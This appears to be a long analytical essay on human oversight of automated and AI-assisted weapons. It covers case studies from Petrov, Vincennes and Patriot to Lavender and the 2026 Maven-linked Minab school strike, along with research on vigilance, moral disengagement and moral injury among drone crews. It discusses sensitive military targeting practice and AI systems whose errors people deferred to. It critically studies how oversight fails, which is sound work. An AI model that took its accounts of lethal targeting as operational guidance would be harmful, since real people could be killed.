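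Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He thought it was lucky that he had been on shift. This fits the idea that operators act on what they think their job is, but it is his opinion, given thirty years later, of what his colleagues would have done. He also said his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm.

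### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and guided missiles to them. In a popular account, Aegis had identified the plane as an airliner and the crew ignored the identification.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, doesn't support that version. Aegis gave the crew the aircraft's height, speed and course, along with the code from its transponder, a device that replies automatically to radar signals. Airliners use that type of code, but military aircraft can send it too. Aegis did not determine what kind of aircraft it was, so the crew had to work that out from the data.

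The recorded data correctly showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route, but members of the crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. A sailor had also reported a military code associated with the F-14, a fighter Iran flew, but the recordings contained no such code from the airliner. According to the inquiry, the sailor's equipment had probably stayed pointed at the airport the airliner had left and picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.

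Fogarty attributed the misreading to stress and to "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". He also concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The accident is therefore a poor example of automation bias. Giving people the final decision did harm here because they added wrong information to the system's data.

Rogers could have stopped the attack. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats the whole time. One officer warned that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. Captain David Carlson, aboard the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, had judged that the aircraft was no threat. He later wrote that he was in disbelief when he heard that *Vincennes* was going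 to fire, but he did not intervene in time.

Rogers said afterwards that he had acted to defend his ship and crew. Captains in the Gulf had a recent reason to see their job that way. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had removed the ship's captain from command. If an F-14 really had been diving at Rogers's ship, even a fairly doubtful identification could have justified firing. Either a more cautious captain or an accurate report of the airliner's altitude might therefore have saved it.

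### Patriot batteries, 2003

Crews operating the Patriot, a US air defence system that can fire automatically, shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

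A British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the jet's flight path fitted the criteria. The jet also failed to answer the battery's electronic identification request, probably because of a fault in its equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide, thought a missile was coming for them, and fired. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the jet's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

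The board also reported that the Army had taught these crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on recognising threats and included little on recognising false alarms. Patriot operators who accepted these lessons would have seen waiting as a failure to do the job. In identity theory's terms, the crew that shot down the Tornado seem to have met their own standard for how an operator should act.

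In the second accident, the operators had less control than they may have realised. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Nobody ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready was enough for it to fire.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had been trained to trust the software. It also pointed out that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, crews would have seen about as many false missiles as real ones. Even if the software had been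 very accurate in tests, an operator could therefore have had little way of knowing whether to believe a particular alarm.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, studied the crews after the accidents. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he says automation had turned them from controllers, who identified aircraft themselves, into monitors of a machine that identified aircraft for them. The Army then cut back on the training and experience they needed to catch the machine's mistakes. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

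Nothing in the inquiries suggests that either group of operators believed the aircraft they fired on was friendly. They deferred to the machine, as they had been taught to do. A stronger sense of responsibility might not have saved the Tornado's crew, since the operators who fired on it probably felt responsible for protecting their battery.

### Lavender and the "20 seconds" in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli military software system. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked with AI targeting. They said Lavender scores people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

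The officers said the army approved wide use of these lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% were right. The people wrongly listed included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, and thought he contributed only a stamp of approval. Officers mostly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women members.

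The "20 seconds" is one officer's estimate of how long he spent on a target at one stage of the war. It excludes other steps between a name appearing on a list and a bomb falling, such as locating the man, and no public records exist to test it against. The content of the check matters more than its length. Looking for a man's voice or name can't distinguish a fighter from a policeman, so by this account the officers could have spent five minutes on the same check and caught hardly any more errors.

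The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender does, but both could be partly true if the written rules required a check that some units didn't carry out. The officers gave detailed, first-hand testimony, but they were anonymous and all spoke to the same journalist.

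Later reporting focused more on the risk to civilians that commanders had decided to accept. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, even when the targets were low-ranking fighters. Abraham's sources had also mentioned a limit of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

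Operators who question targets' identities can do little about deaths that their commanders have already accepted. Suppose a unit carries out 100 strikes, each killing the target and 15 bystanders, and 10 of the targets are misidentified. The strikes kill 1,510 people who are not militants. An operator who caught all ten misidentifications would save 160 of them: the ten men and the 150 people near them. The other 1,350 would still die because they were near correctly identified targets. These totals are only illustrative, since real strikes often killed fewer people than the limit allowed.

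The testimony is also some of the only evidence of how people with this job thought about it. One officer said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. He deferred to the machine for what he considered a moral reason. Another described superiors shouting for more targets. The Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments were wary of AI intelligence, but they had no superiors shouting at them and were not working under a policy that 90% was good enough.

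### The Maven system and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US planners used the Maven Smart System to prepare. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Washington Post, 2026) reports that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied coordinates. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that it helped planners choose weapons. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about one every 86 seconds, but reviewers did not necessarily have 86 seconds for each. The United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades, and analysts added hundreds more in the weeks before the war.

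The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the places hit that morning. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts range up to 182. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. The Post found from satellite images that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that a play area was visible by 2017.

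#### What investigators have found

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Investigators reportedly submitted a version in April, but O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased. The public knows about the findings only through leaks. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. As of June, the US had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

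Leaks about how the old data stayed in the database are more detailed but less certain. Twenty-five senators cited press reports about the inquiry in a July letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). According to those reports, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but did so in a tool that wasn't connected to the targeting database. Others looked at the site several times in later years, and nobody updated the database.

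This is the closest thing to an operator's doubt in the case, but it came seven years before the strike. No strike was pending in 2019, so the analyst had nothing to refuse. It is not publicly known whether the analyst considered warning the targeting staff part of the job or assumed that the tool would do it. The analyst, who knew about the school, seems never to have been in contact with the people who approved the target.

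#### Warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

There may also have been warnings at the time. Anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date and approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources, quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which also cites CNN's sources, the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

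If this is right, the usual fear about oversight had things backwards at Minab. The software raised the doubt and people overruled it.

However, an alert about old data may not have seemed like much of a reason to stop. In an invented example, 98% of the entries in a database are still military sites. The alert appears on every entry that is no longer military, but also on 80% of those that still are, because most of the files are old. An entry with an alert is then still about 97.5% likely to be military, and a commander who dropped every such target would lose about 80% of the list. But a school doesn't move, and the planners had weeks. Unlike an operator with twenty seconds on the farm track, the commanders apparently had time to order new checks of satellite images before approving any target.

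#### How much the AI had to do with it

Accounts of the AI's part differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. A former senior defence official told the Post that the school was probably on a target list before Maven was involved. Bloomberg later reported that investigators had also found overreliance on AI. According to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. The article's headline goes further than its evidence.

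That claim is hard to reconcile with CNN's, unless the alerts came from a different system than the one the staff relied on, or covered only the age of the data, not the contradiction in it. If the staff expected Maven to find such problems, they may have made an error of omission, like the students in Skitka's flight simulation. But the claim is secondhand and attributed to unnamed officials, so it is weak evidence until the Pentagon publishes the inquiry.

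Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army information operations officer, thinks flawed intelligence was the more likely cause. In *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), he says people validated the strike using satellite images and intelligence reviews. But he worries that reviewers increasingly check whether a recommendation follows from the model's logic instead of challenging it independently. The Minab strike would have passed such a check, because the file listed the building as part of a naval base, which was a logical target.

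Whether the attack was unlawful is a separate question. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. This is an advocacy group's allegation, but the reported warnings would strengthen it.

#### Whether anyone objected before the strike

Nobody has publicly identified anyone who questioned this target in the days before the attack. The Post reported that a three-star commander usually approves targets, or someone higher for sensitive ones, but that it was unclear who had approved the school as a target. One person familiar with the strike said there had been "some confusion on why it was on the target list", apparently referring to confusion after the strike.

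Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven that let it re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Maven still can't correct the underlying databases. The changes could help analysts who want to check a target, but if commanders did bypass the old warnings to save time, they could bypass the new ones too. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can make the same mistake faster.

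### Ukrainian crews and drones that finish the attack

Of the operators in these cases, Ukrainian drone crews come closest to supervising a weapon that completes an attack itself. With terminal guidance, the pilot flies a small drone towards a target and marks the target on the screen, then software steers the drone for the last stretch. Crews want terminal guidance mainly because jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

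The pilot has chosen the target, so there is usually no machine nomination to disagree with, and any conflict would come later. In a hypothetical case, the pilot marks a military truck, and the software's lock slips to a civilian van as the drone passes behind a tree. The pilot can take back control if the link still works, but if jamming has cut it, the pilot can neither see the mistake nor stop the attack. The software is most useful when jamming makes an override impossible, so much of the pilot's responsibility has to lie in checking what else is nearby and deciding when to lock on.

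Published accounts come mostly from manufacturers and officials, and concentrate on range, jamming and hit rates. For example, Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the Minab strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Developers know how their software fails, but they also sell it. There seems to be no published study of how often Ukrainian pilots abort after the software has locked on, or whether they regard a hit after an automatic dive as their own.

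### Objections and refusals on the record

The clearest public example of someone catching an AI targeting error in war comes from an Israeli intelligence officer who spoke to the Associated Press in 2025. The targeting system had linked people to militants because their profiles included a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which listed at least 1,000 students taking exams. The officer said an Arabic-speaking colleague spotted the mistake, and that the students might otherwise have become targets.

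The colleague had information the machine evidently lacked, and enough time to open the file. Advocates of human oversight hope it will work this way. Catching the mistake also seems to have required no courage, since nobody had ordered the strikes yet and the mistake was obvious once someone could read the list. Hardly any public cases describe the harder situation, in which an operator rejects an AI-nominated target that a commander wants to hit.

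Public refusals by people in related jobs have mostly been about something broader than a particular target. In 2014, before Lavender was in use, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, refused to take part in operations against Palestinians, largely because of how the unit used surveillance. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the programme behind the present system. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Those employees built software and never approved a strike, and the same is true of Anthropic, whose AI model Claude was part of Maven in the Iran war. According to the Post, Anthropic forbade Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration declared the company's objections a "supply chain risk" and began replacing the model.

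Some military officers are on record as objecting in cases with no reported AI role. Task & Purpose mentions Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel who pressed his chain of command to investigate a deadly US airstrike in Syria in 2019. He was objecting after the fact, to how the military had handled the strike. Senior commanders have objected to policy as well. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked top commanders in 2025 about cutting the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm. They all advised him in private to keep it, but he cut it anyway.

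Objectors may also notice what happens to people who deliver unwelcome judgements. Cohen reports that Jeffrey Kruse lost his job as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after its assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Cohen's sources link his removal to the fact that the agency was never asked for a full intelligence review of Minab. A US official said instead that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review. Even if the official is right, an analyst who has heard the sources' explanation may be slower to question the next target.

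### Why successful refusals are missing

The public record would contain few refusals even if operators refused often, because a stopped strike leaves nothing to investigate. An operator who refuses to strike a man carrying a spade may spend years wondering whether it was a rifle.

Suppose that operators in each of two units doubt 1,000 targets in a year, and that 30% of those targets are unlawful. Operators in the first unit stop 900 of the strikes, and those in the second stop 100. If 30% of the targets they still strike are unlawful, the first unit carries out 30 unlawful strikes despite a doubt and the second carries out 270. An investigator who examined only unlawful strikes would find that, in both units, every operator who had a doubt went ahead. To see how differently the units responded to doubt, the investigator would also need to know about the strikes that operators stopped.

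Near misses do sometimes become public. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false and made with AI, but the military had begun planning a response. The public learned of this months later, and only because sources talked to CNN. Petrov's decision stayed secret until the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. His fame is also a selection effect, because people would remember an officer who had dismissed a real attack very differently.

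Testimony can also be biased, and it's not obvious in which direction. The six officers who spoke about Lavender may have been unusually troubled by what they had done, in which case their colleagues could have been more comfortable with the system. Or officers who checked targets carefully may have had no wrongdoing to report and so no reason to contact a journalist. If the six officers are telling the truth, their accounts establish that a practice existed, but not how common it was.

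Better evidence already exists for Minab, because investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. They had the chance to ask them what they saw on their screens, whether anything bothered them and whose job they thought it was to check. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command allows only a handful of officers to read those interviews.

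## Distress, moral disengagement and lost attention among operators

Most experiments and accident inquiries examine a single session or strike, but operators may do the job for years. Someone who would have stopped the strike on the farm track in their first month might let it go ahead in their thirtieth. The word "disengaged", often used to describe such an operator, covers at least three different problems.

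Operators whose attention has lapsed don't notice the spade. Morally disengaged operators notice it but don't feel that approving the strike would be wrong or that the man's death would be their fault. When operators leave the job or find ways to avoid shifts with strikes, the decision passes to somebody who may care less.

Researchers measure attention by filming people at work, tracking their eyes or counting the events they miss. They measure moral disengagement with questionnaires, and departures with personnel records and exit interviews. None of these measures can replace the others, because an operator might watch the screen for ten hours without caring who gets hit, while a colleague who cares a great deal might be too tired to notice that someone is carrying a spade rather than a weapon.

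### Watching a system that is nearly always right

In the Second World War, British radar operators tended to miss submarines late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by having people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began missing noticeably more jumps within the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

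Watching a reliable machine is especially hard because its errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. It is partly reasonable to dismiss more doubts when errors are rare. If a machine is right 999 times out of 1,000 and an operator judges 80% of targets correctly, the operator's objection justifies stopping a strike only if a wrongful killing is at least about 250 times as bad as a missed target. Operators who have learned how rarely the machine errs may therefore dismiss doubts they would once have acted on, even if they are watching closely.

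*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes a disagreement among researchers about how far laboratory results apply to real monitoring jobs. Sceptics point out that people in these jobs often get breaks, and that laboratory displays may be unusually dull. Others reply that automation turns people from controllers into monitors however good the display is, as happened to the Patriot crews.

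*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment closest to an operator's job. Participants spent four hours supervising several simulated uncrewed vehicles that mostly ran themselves and needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. When a vehicle found a target, participants used a colour code to label it hostile or friendly, and ordered a vehicle to fire if the target was hostile. According to MIT News, the researchers filmed participants to see when they turned away from the screen.

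Participants were distracted for almost half the time, and their ability to concentrate declined over the session. The best performer paid the most attention, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for nearly a third of the session, and most of the top five were distracted for even longer. The runner-up habitually switched back to the task at regular intervals, and Cummings and colleagues suggest that people can manage boredom this way. *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, an MIT thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, found that overall, people who gave the task more direct attention did better.

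Regular checking may not work for an operator on the loop. Suppose an operator watches for two minutes, looks away for one, and repeats this all shift. The operator will catch any problem that stays visible for more than a minute. But if wrong engagements are visible for only twenty seconds before the weapon fires, the operator will miss 22% of them completely and notice some others too late to act.

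The simulated vehicles also prompted participants when the vehicles needed input. Software that had misclassified a spade as a rifle would not detect the error, so it would send no prompt. Participants never had to doubt a target, because of the colour code. The experiment shows how often people look away during a dull task, but not how well they judge what they see once their attention returns.

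### Bandura's eight mechanisms

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people usually avoid doing wrong because they expect to blame themselves for it. Moral disengagement is his term for the ways of thinking that switch off this self-blame, and he described eight of them. The operator's words in the table are invented.

| Mechanism | How it works | What an operator might say |
|---|---|---|
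| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a good cause | "This keeps our patrols alive." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a harmless name | "We serviced the target." |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets it beside something worse | "Artillery would have flattened the village." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Puts it on an authority | "The colonel wanted it, and the system marked him." |
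| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads it across a group | "Six people looked at this before me." |
| Distortion of consequences | Ignores or plays down the harm | "Clean hit. Next one." |
| Dehumanisation | Strips the victim of human qualities | "It's a heat signature." |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victim responsible | "He shouldn't have been out there." |

Several of these remarks might be true. Perhaps artillery would have killed more people and six colleagues did check the target. Even a true remark becomes moral disengagement when it stops the operator from asking whether this man should die. Questionnaires can't easily detect when this happens, because they mostly measure how much people agree with such remarks.

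No published study appears to have measured Bandura's mechanisms in drone crews or targeting staff. The nearest equivalent may be a 2005 study by Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo of staff at prisons in three southern US states. Like drone crews, execution teams kill through an official procedure that divides the work among several people. Team members were more inclined than other staff to justify executions, deny personal responsibility and dehumanise prisoners. Staff who comforted the families rejected these views most strongly. The job may have changed the executioners, or people who already held these views may have been more willing to do it.

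Research on drone crews provides only weak evidence of moral disengagement. The Independent Medical Expert Group's *The Hazards, Risks and Adverse Health Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2020), a report to the British government, describes a survey of 296 US crew members in which 7% to 17% had a distant and negative attitude to their work. But crew members can be cynical about their job and still care about the people on the screen. Crews have reportedly called people who run from a strike "squirters", which looks like dehumanisation, though slang can also be a way to cope with work that still distresses them. The Belgian cadets who felt less responsible when a machine helped them may have been displacing responsibility, but their choices hardly changed.

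### How distressed drone crews are

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a lasting reaction to trauma, with symptoms such as flashbacks, avoidance and being constantly on edge. Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. It involves guilt, shame or a sense of betrayal more than fear, and the American Psychiatric Association doesn't recognise it as a disorder.

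Surveys of US Air Force crews have found PTSD symptoms in a small minority. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,100 crew members for *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (2014). According to *Remotely Piloted Air Systems and Moral Injury* (Woolley, 2025), a thesis by an RAF officer, 1.57% of them had high levels of PTSD symptoms and 10.72% of general distress.

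*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) reported that 6.15% of 715 crew members who had watched at least one traumatic event in real time met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The risk was higher among those who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders, and among those who had more often felt they shared responsibility for bystanders' injuries or deaths. Whether the crew had anticipated the danger to bystanders made no difference. The risk was also higher among those who worked 51 or more hours a week. These results depend on about 44 people who met the criteria, all of whom chose to answer an online survey.

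*Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) compared the medical records of 2,856 operators with those of about 676,000 other enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014. After adjusting for differences such as age and combat experience, it found that operators had a 34% lower risk of a PTSD diagnosis. Operators were also 35% less likely to be screened for PTSD, so doctors may have missed some cases, although the analysis tried to allow for this. The comparison group included soldiers who had been in ground combat, and some Army drone operators only carry out surveillance.

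*Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* (Phillips, Sherwood and colleagues, 2019) found no probable PTSD in a British sample of 40 men. But 30% had milder PTSD symptoms that were likely to affect their work, and 70% said that psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning. The men's rates of mental health problems were no higher than those of other British military groups. The Independent Medical Expert Group adds that the men answered the questionnaire at an away day that included a briefing on stress, which may have made them more aware of their symptoms.

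All these figures could be too low. Woolley points out that aircrew avoid reporting problems because a doctor might stop them from flying.

#### The 2026 research on moral injury

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's School of Aerospace Medicine has studied moral injury directly. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026), presented in August 2026, reports a survey of about 370 active-duty drone personnel. Participants reported how often they had experienced each of 16 kinds of combat event through a screen, and how much support they had from colleagues and leaders. They also completed the Moral Injury Events Scale, which has nine questions about witnessing wrongdoing, doing wrong and being betrayed.

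Events involving non-combatants and events that made people feel responsible had especially strong links with moral injury. People's experiences mattered about twice as much as their support. Those with supportive leaders tended to feel less betrayed. Support sometimes weakened the link between events and moral injury, but the pattern was complicated, and the researchers suggest that some people may feel extra pressure not to disappoint leaders they value.

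The link with events may come partly from the scale's questions, which ask about exposure to things people consider wrong. Somebody who has watched civilians die will probably score high for witnessing wrongdoing, whether or not the memory does lasting harm. The results on support are weaker. Colon Rivera and colleagues ran 128 analyses and found two to three times as many significant effects of this kind as the six or so that chance alone should produce. But the analyses all used the same people's answers, so one quirk in the data could have produced several of these effects.

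Nobody has a reliable figure for how common moral injury is among drone crews. Woolley cites a study of 90 US Marines suggesting that it could be five times as common as PTSD. Multiplying the 1.57% of US crew members with high PTSD symptoms by five gives about 8%. Woolley also applies the multiplier to PTSD estimates for the Australian and British forces as a whole and gets as much as 40% to 60%. These results differ too much for the multiplier to be much use in estimating how many operators are affected.

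### Shifts and killing

Working hours seem to explain more of crews' everyday stress and exhaustion than killing does. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a survey of more than 800 US crew members in which 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high stress. Researchers linked stress symptoms more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat. In the survey of 296 crew members, 14% to 26% were exhausted, and they blamed long hours, boredom, family problems and shift work. The British operators complained most about the timing of their work and shift patterns. RAF crews typically worked 10 to 12 hours a day, six days on and three off, often with start times that varied widely within the same week.

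Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, mention another study in which the more distressed crew members did not see remote warfare as a significant cause of their distress. Some of this may be because people find it easier to complain about shifts than about killing, but probably not all of it, because the surveys agree closely.

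Seeing a civilian die could still be far worse for an operator than working bad shifts. In a hypothetical unit of 1,000 people, bad shifts raise everyone's risk of serious distress by five percentage points, and seeing a civilian die raises it by 30 points for the 40 people who have seen it. Bad shifts then cause 50 cases and civilian deaths cause 12. A survey of the whole unit would correctly show that shifts are the bigger problem overall, even though seeing a civilian die raises a person's risk six times as much.

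Exhaustion and guilt also threaten oversight in different ways. Exhausted operators are more likely to miss the spade, and they may not realise they are missing things, since most of the 296 crew members still felt effective at their jobs. A better rota would help them, but it would not relieve the guilt that other operators feel about an earlier strike, and those operators may see the spade clearly.

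### Who leaves, and who remains

The Independent Medical Expert Group heard of recruits withdrawing from RAF drone training because of stress. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that people who have had more morally injurious experiences may be more likely to leave, though they didn't test this. Operators with two conflicting identities can also avoid strikes without resigning, by swapping shifts or asking for surveillance work.

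Oversight could weaken if operators who object to doubtful strikes leave more often than others, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 30 of a unit's 100 operators would stop a doubtful strike. Each year 40% of these objectors and 10% of the other operators leave, and 30% of the replacements are objectors. After five years the unit would have about 13 objectors, and the number would eventually settle at about 10. An outsider might conclude that the job had hardened the operators, even though the decline came entirely from objectors leaving at a higher rate.

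An operator who is exhausted, or who now rejects every target, may be better off in another job, so commanders shouldn't necessarily try to keep everyone. But if the people most troubled by bad strikes leave first, surveys of serving crews will understate the distress the work causes, and the unit will lose the operators most likely to object.

### Whether autonomy would spare operators

Paul Scharre wrote in *Army of None* that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons "bore the burden of killing", although he also asked what sort of people we would be if we handed that burden over. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar go further and treat sparing soldiers such trauma as an ethical reason to deploy machines in their place.

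In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, expects operators to remain vulnerable. Alexander argues that they can become morally "enmeshed" with a weapon and feel answerable for what it does, even though the weapon selects the targets. Alexander describes the article as a "theoretical exploration", and it includes no data from people who have operated autonomous weapons.

One explanation draws on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who thought that a person and the tool they use form a "collective" that acts as one. When a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, the chimp plus the stick "reach" it, in the plural. Alexander compares this to a Marine, who feels responsible for where a bullet goes even though he can't control it after firing. But the Marine chose whom to aim at. The theory is also too broad, since the software's designers, the mechanics and the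 satellite that carries the signal all belong to the collective, and it doesn't predict which of them will be distressed. Alexander's comparison with a commander, who feels responsible for troops acting on their own, is more convincing. But that feeling comes from the military tradition of command responsibility, so the comparison is an argument about roles and doesn't need Latour's theory.

Alexander also points to soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who named their bomb-disposal robots, held funerals for some of them, and occasionally risked their own lives to protect them. However, grieving for a robot is different from feeling guilty about what it did, and these robots saved lives. Research that Alexander quotes even suggests the opposite conclusion. Victoria Groom and colleagues found that people can feel that a robot they steer is part of them, but they respond to an autonomous robot much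 as they would to another person. An operator who responds to an autonomous weapon this way can blame it for what it does.

The argument from moral luck is the strongest. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a truck driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. The driver will feel terrible, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Alexander suggests that the owner of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian would feel something similar, and so would an operator whose weapon kills a farmer. This explains how someone could feel responsible without being in control.

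There is some evidence for this kind of reaction. In the survey of 715 US crew members, those who had more often watched enemy forces kill bystanders were more likely to have PTSD symptoms, although the crews had not caused those deaths. However, someone who launches a Harpy at a distant radar may never learn who was standing beside it, and can't regret deaths they don't know about. Machine advice made the Belgian cadets feel less responsible, but far from free of responsibility.

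Scharre and Alexander could both be right. If 100 soldiers in a ground battle each had a 10% risk of moral injury, and ten operators with autonomous weapons could do the same job at a 30% risk each, the expected number of cases would fall from ten to three, as Scharre would expect, but each operator would face three times the risk that each soldier did. A military that had planned for no cases would have no support ready for those three operators.

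Galliott has also suggested that a system could morally injure operators by limiting their ability to oversee a killing in line with their own values. An operator on the loop who recognises the spade with two seconds left but can't reach the button in time would be in this position, and arguably worse off than an operator who never had a button.

### Whether distress keeps operators objecting

An operator upset by a bad strike may examine the next target more carefully, or may find the distress unbearable and learn not to feel it. Woolley thinks some moral injury is inevitable in war, and that its complete absence from the RAF could indicate a serious cultural problem. Killing can become routine for Reaper crews, who may then not recognise that they need help, so the RAF requires trauma support after every strike on a human target instead of relying on crews to ask for it.

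Low distress isn't always a bad sign. A unit might have little of it because it rarely kills the wrong people, or because its members look after one another.

Some ways of protecting operators could make them less likely to object. Woolley recommends discussing killing before missions and making clear that accountability lies with the chain of command and the service. Research on British veterans offers some support, since those who had come to terms with a moral injury said that placing the blame elsewhere had been essential. Bandura would call this displacement of responsibility. It may be both kind and accurate after a strike that nobody could have known was wrong, but the same message before a strike might persuade an operator that doubts about the target are someone else's responsibility.

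Commanders could try to avoid this by dividing responsibility more precisely, so that they answer for the decision to strike and each crew member answers for reporting what they see. RAF procedure already gives crews a reason to think this way, because any member can call for an abort until the last few seconds before impact.

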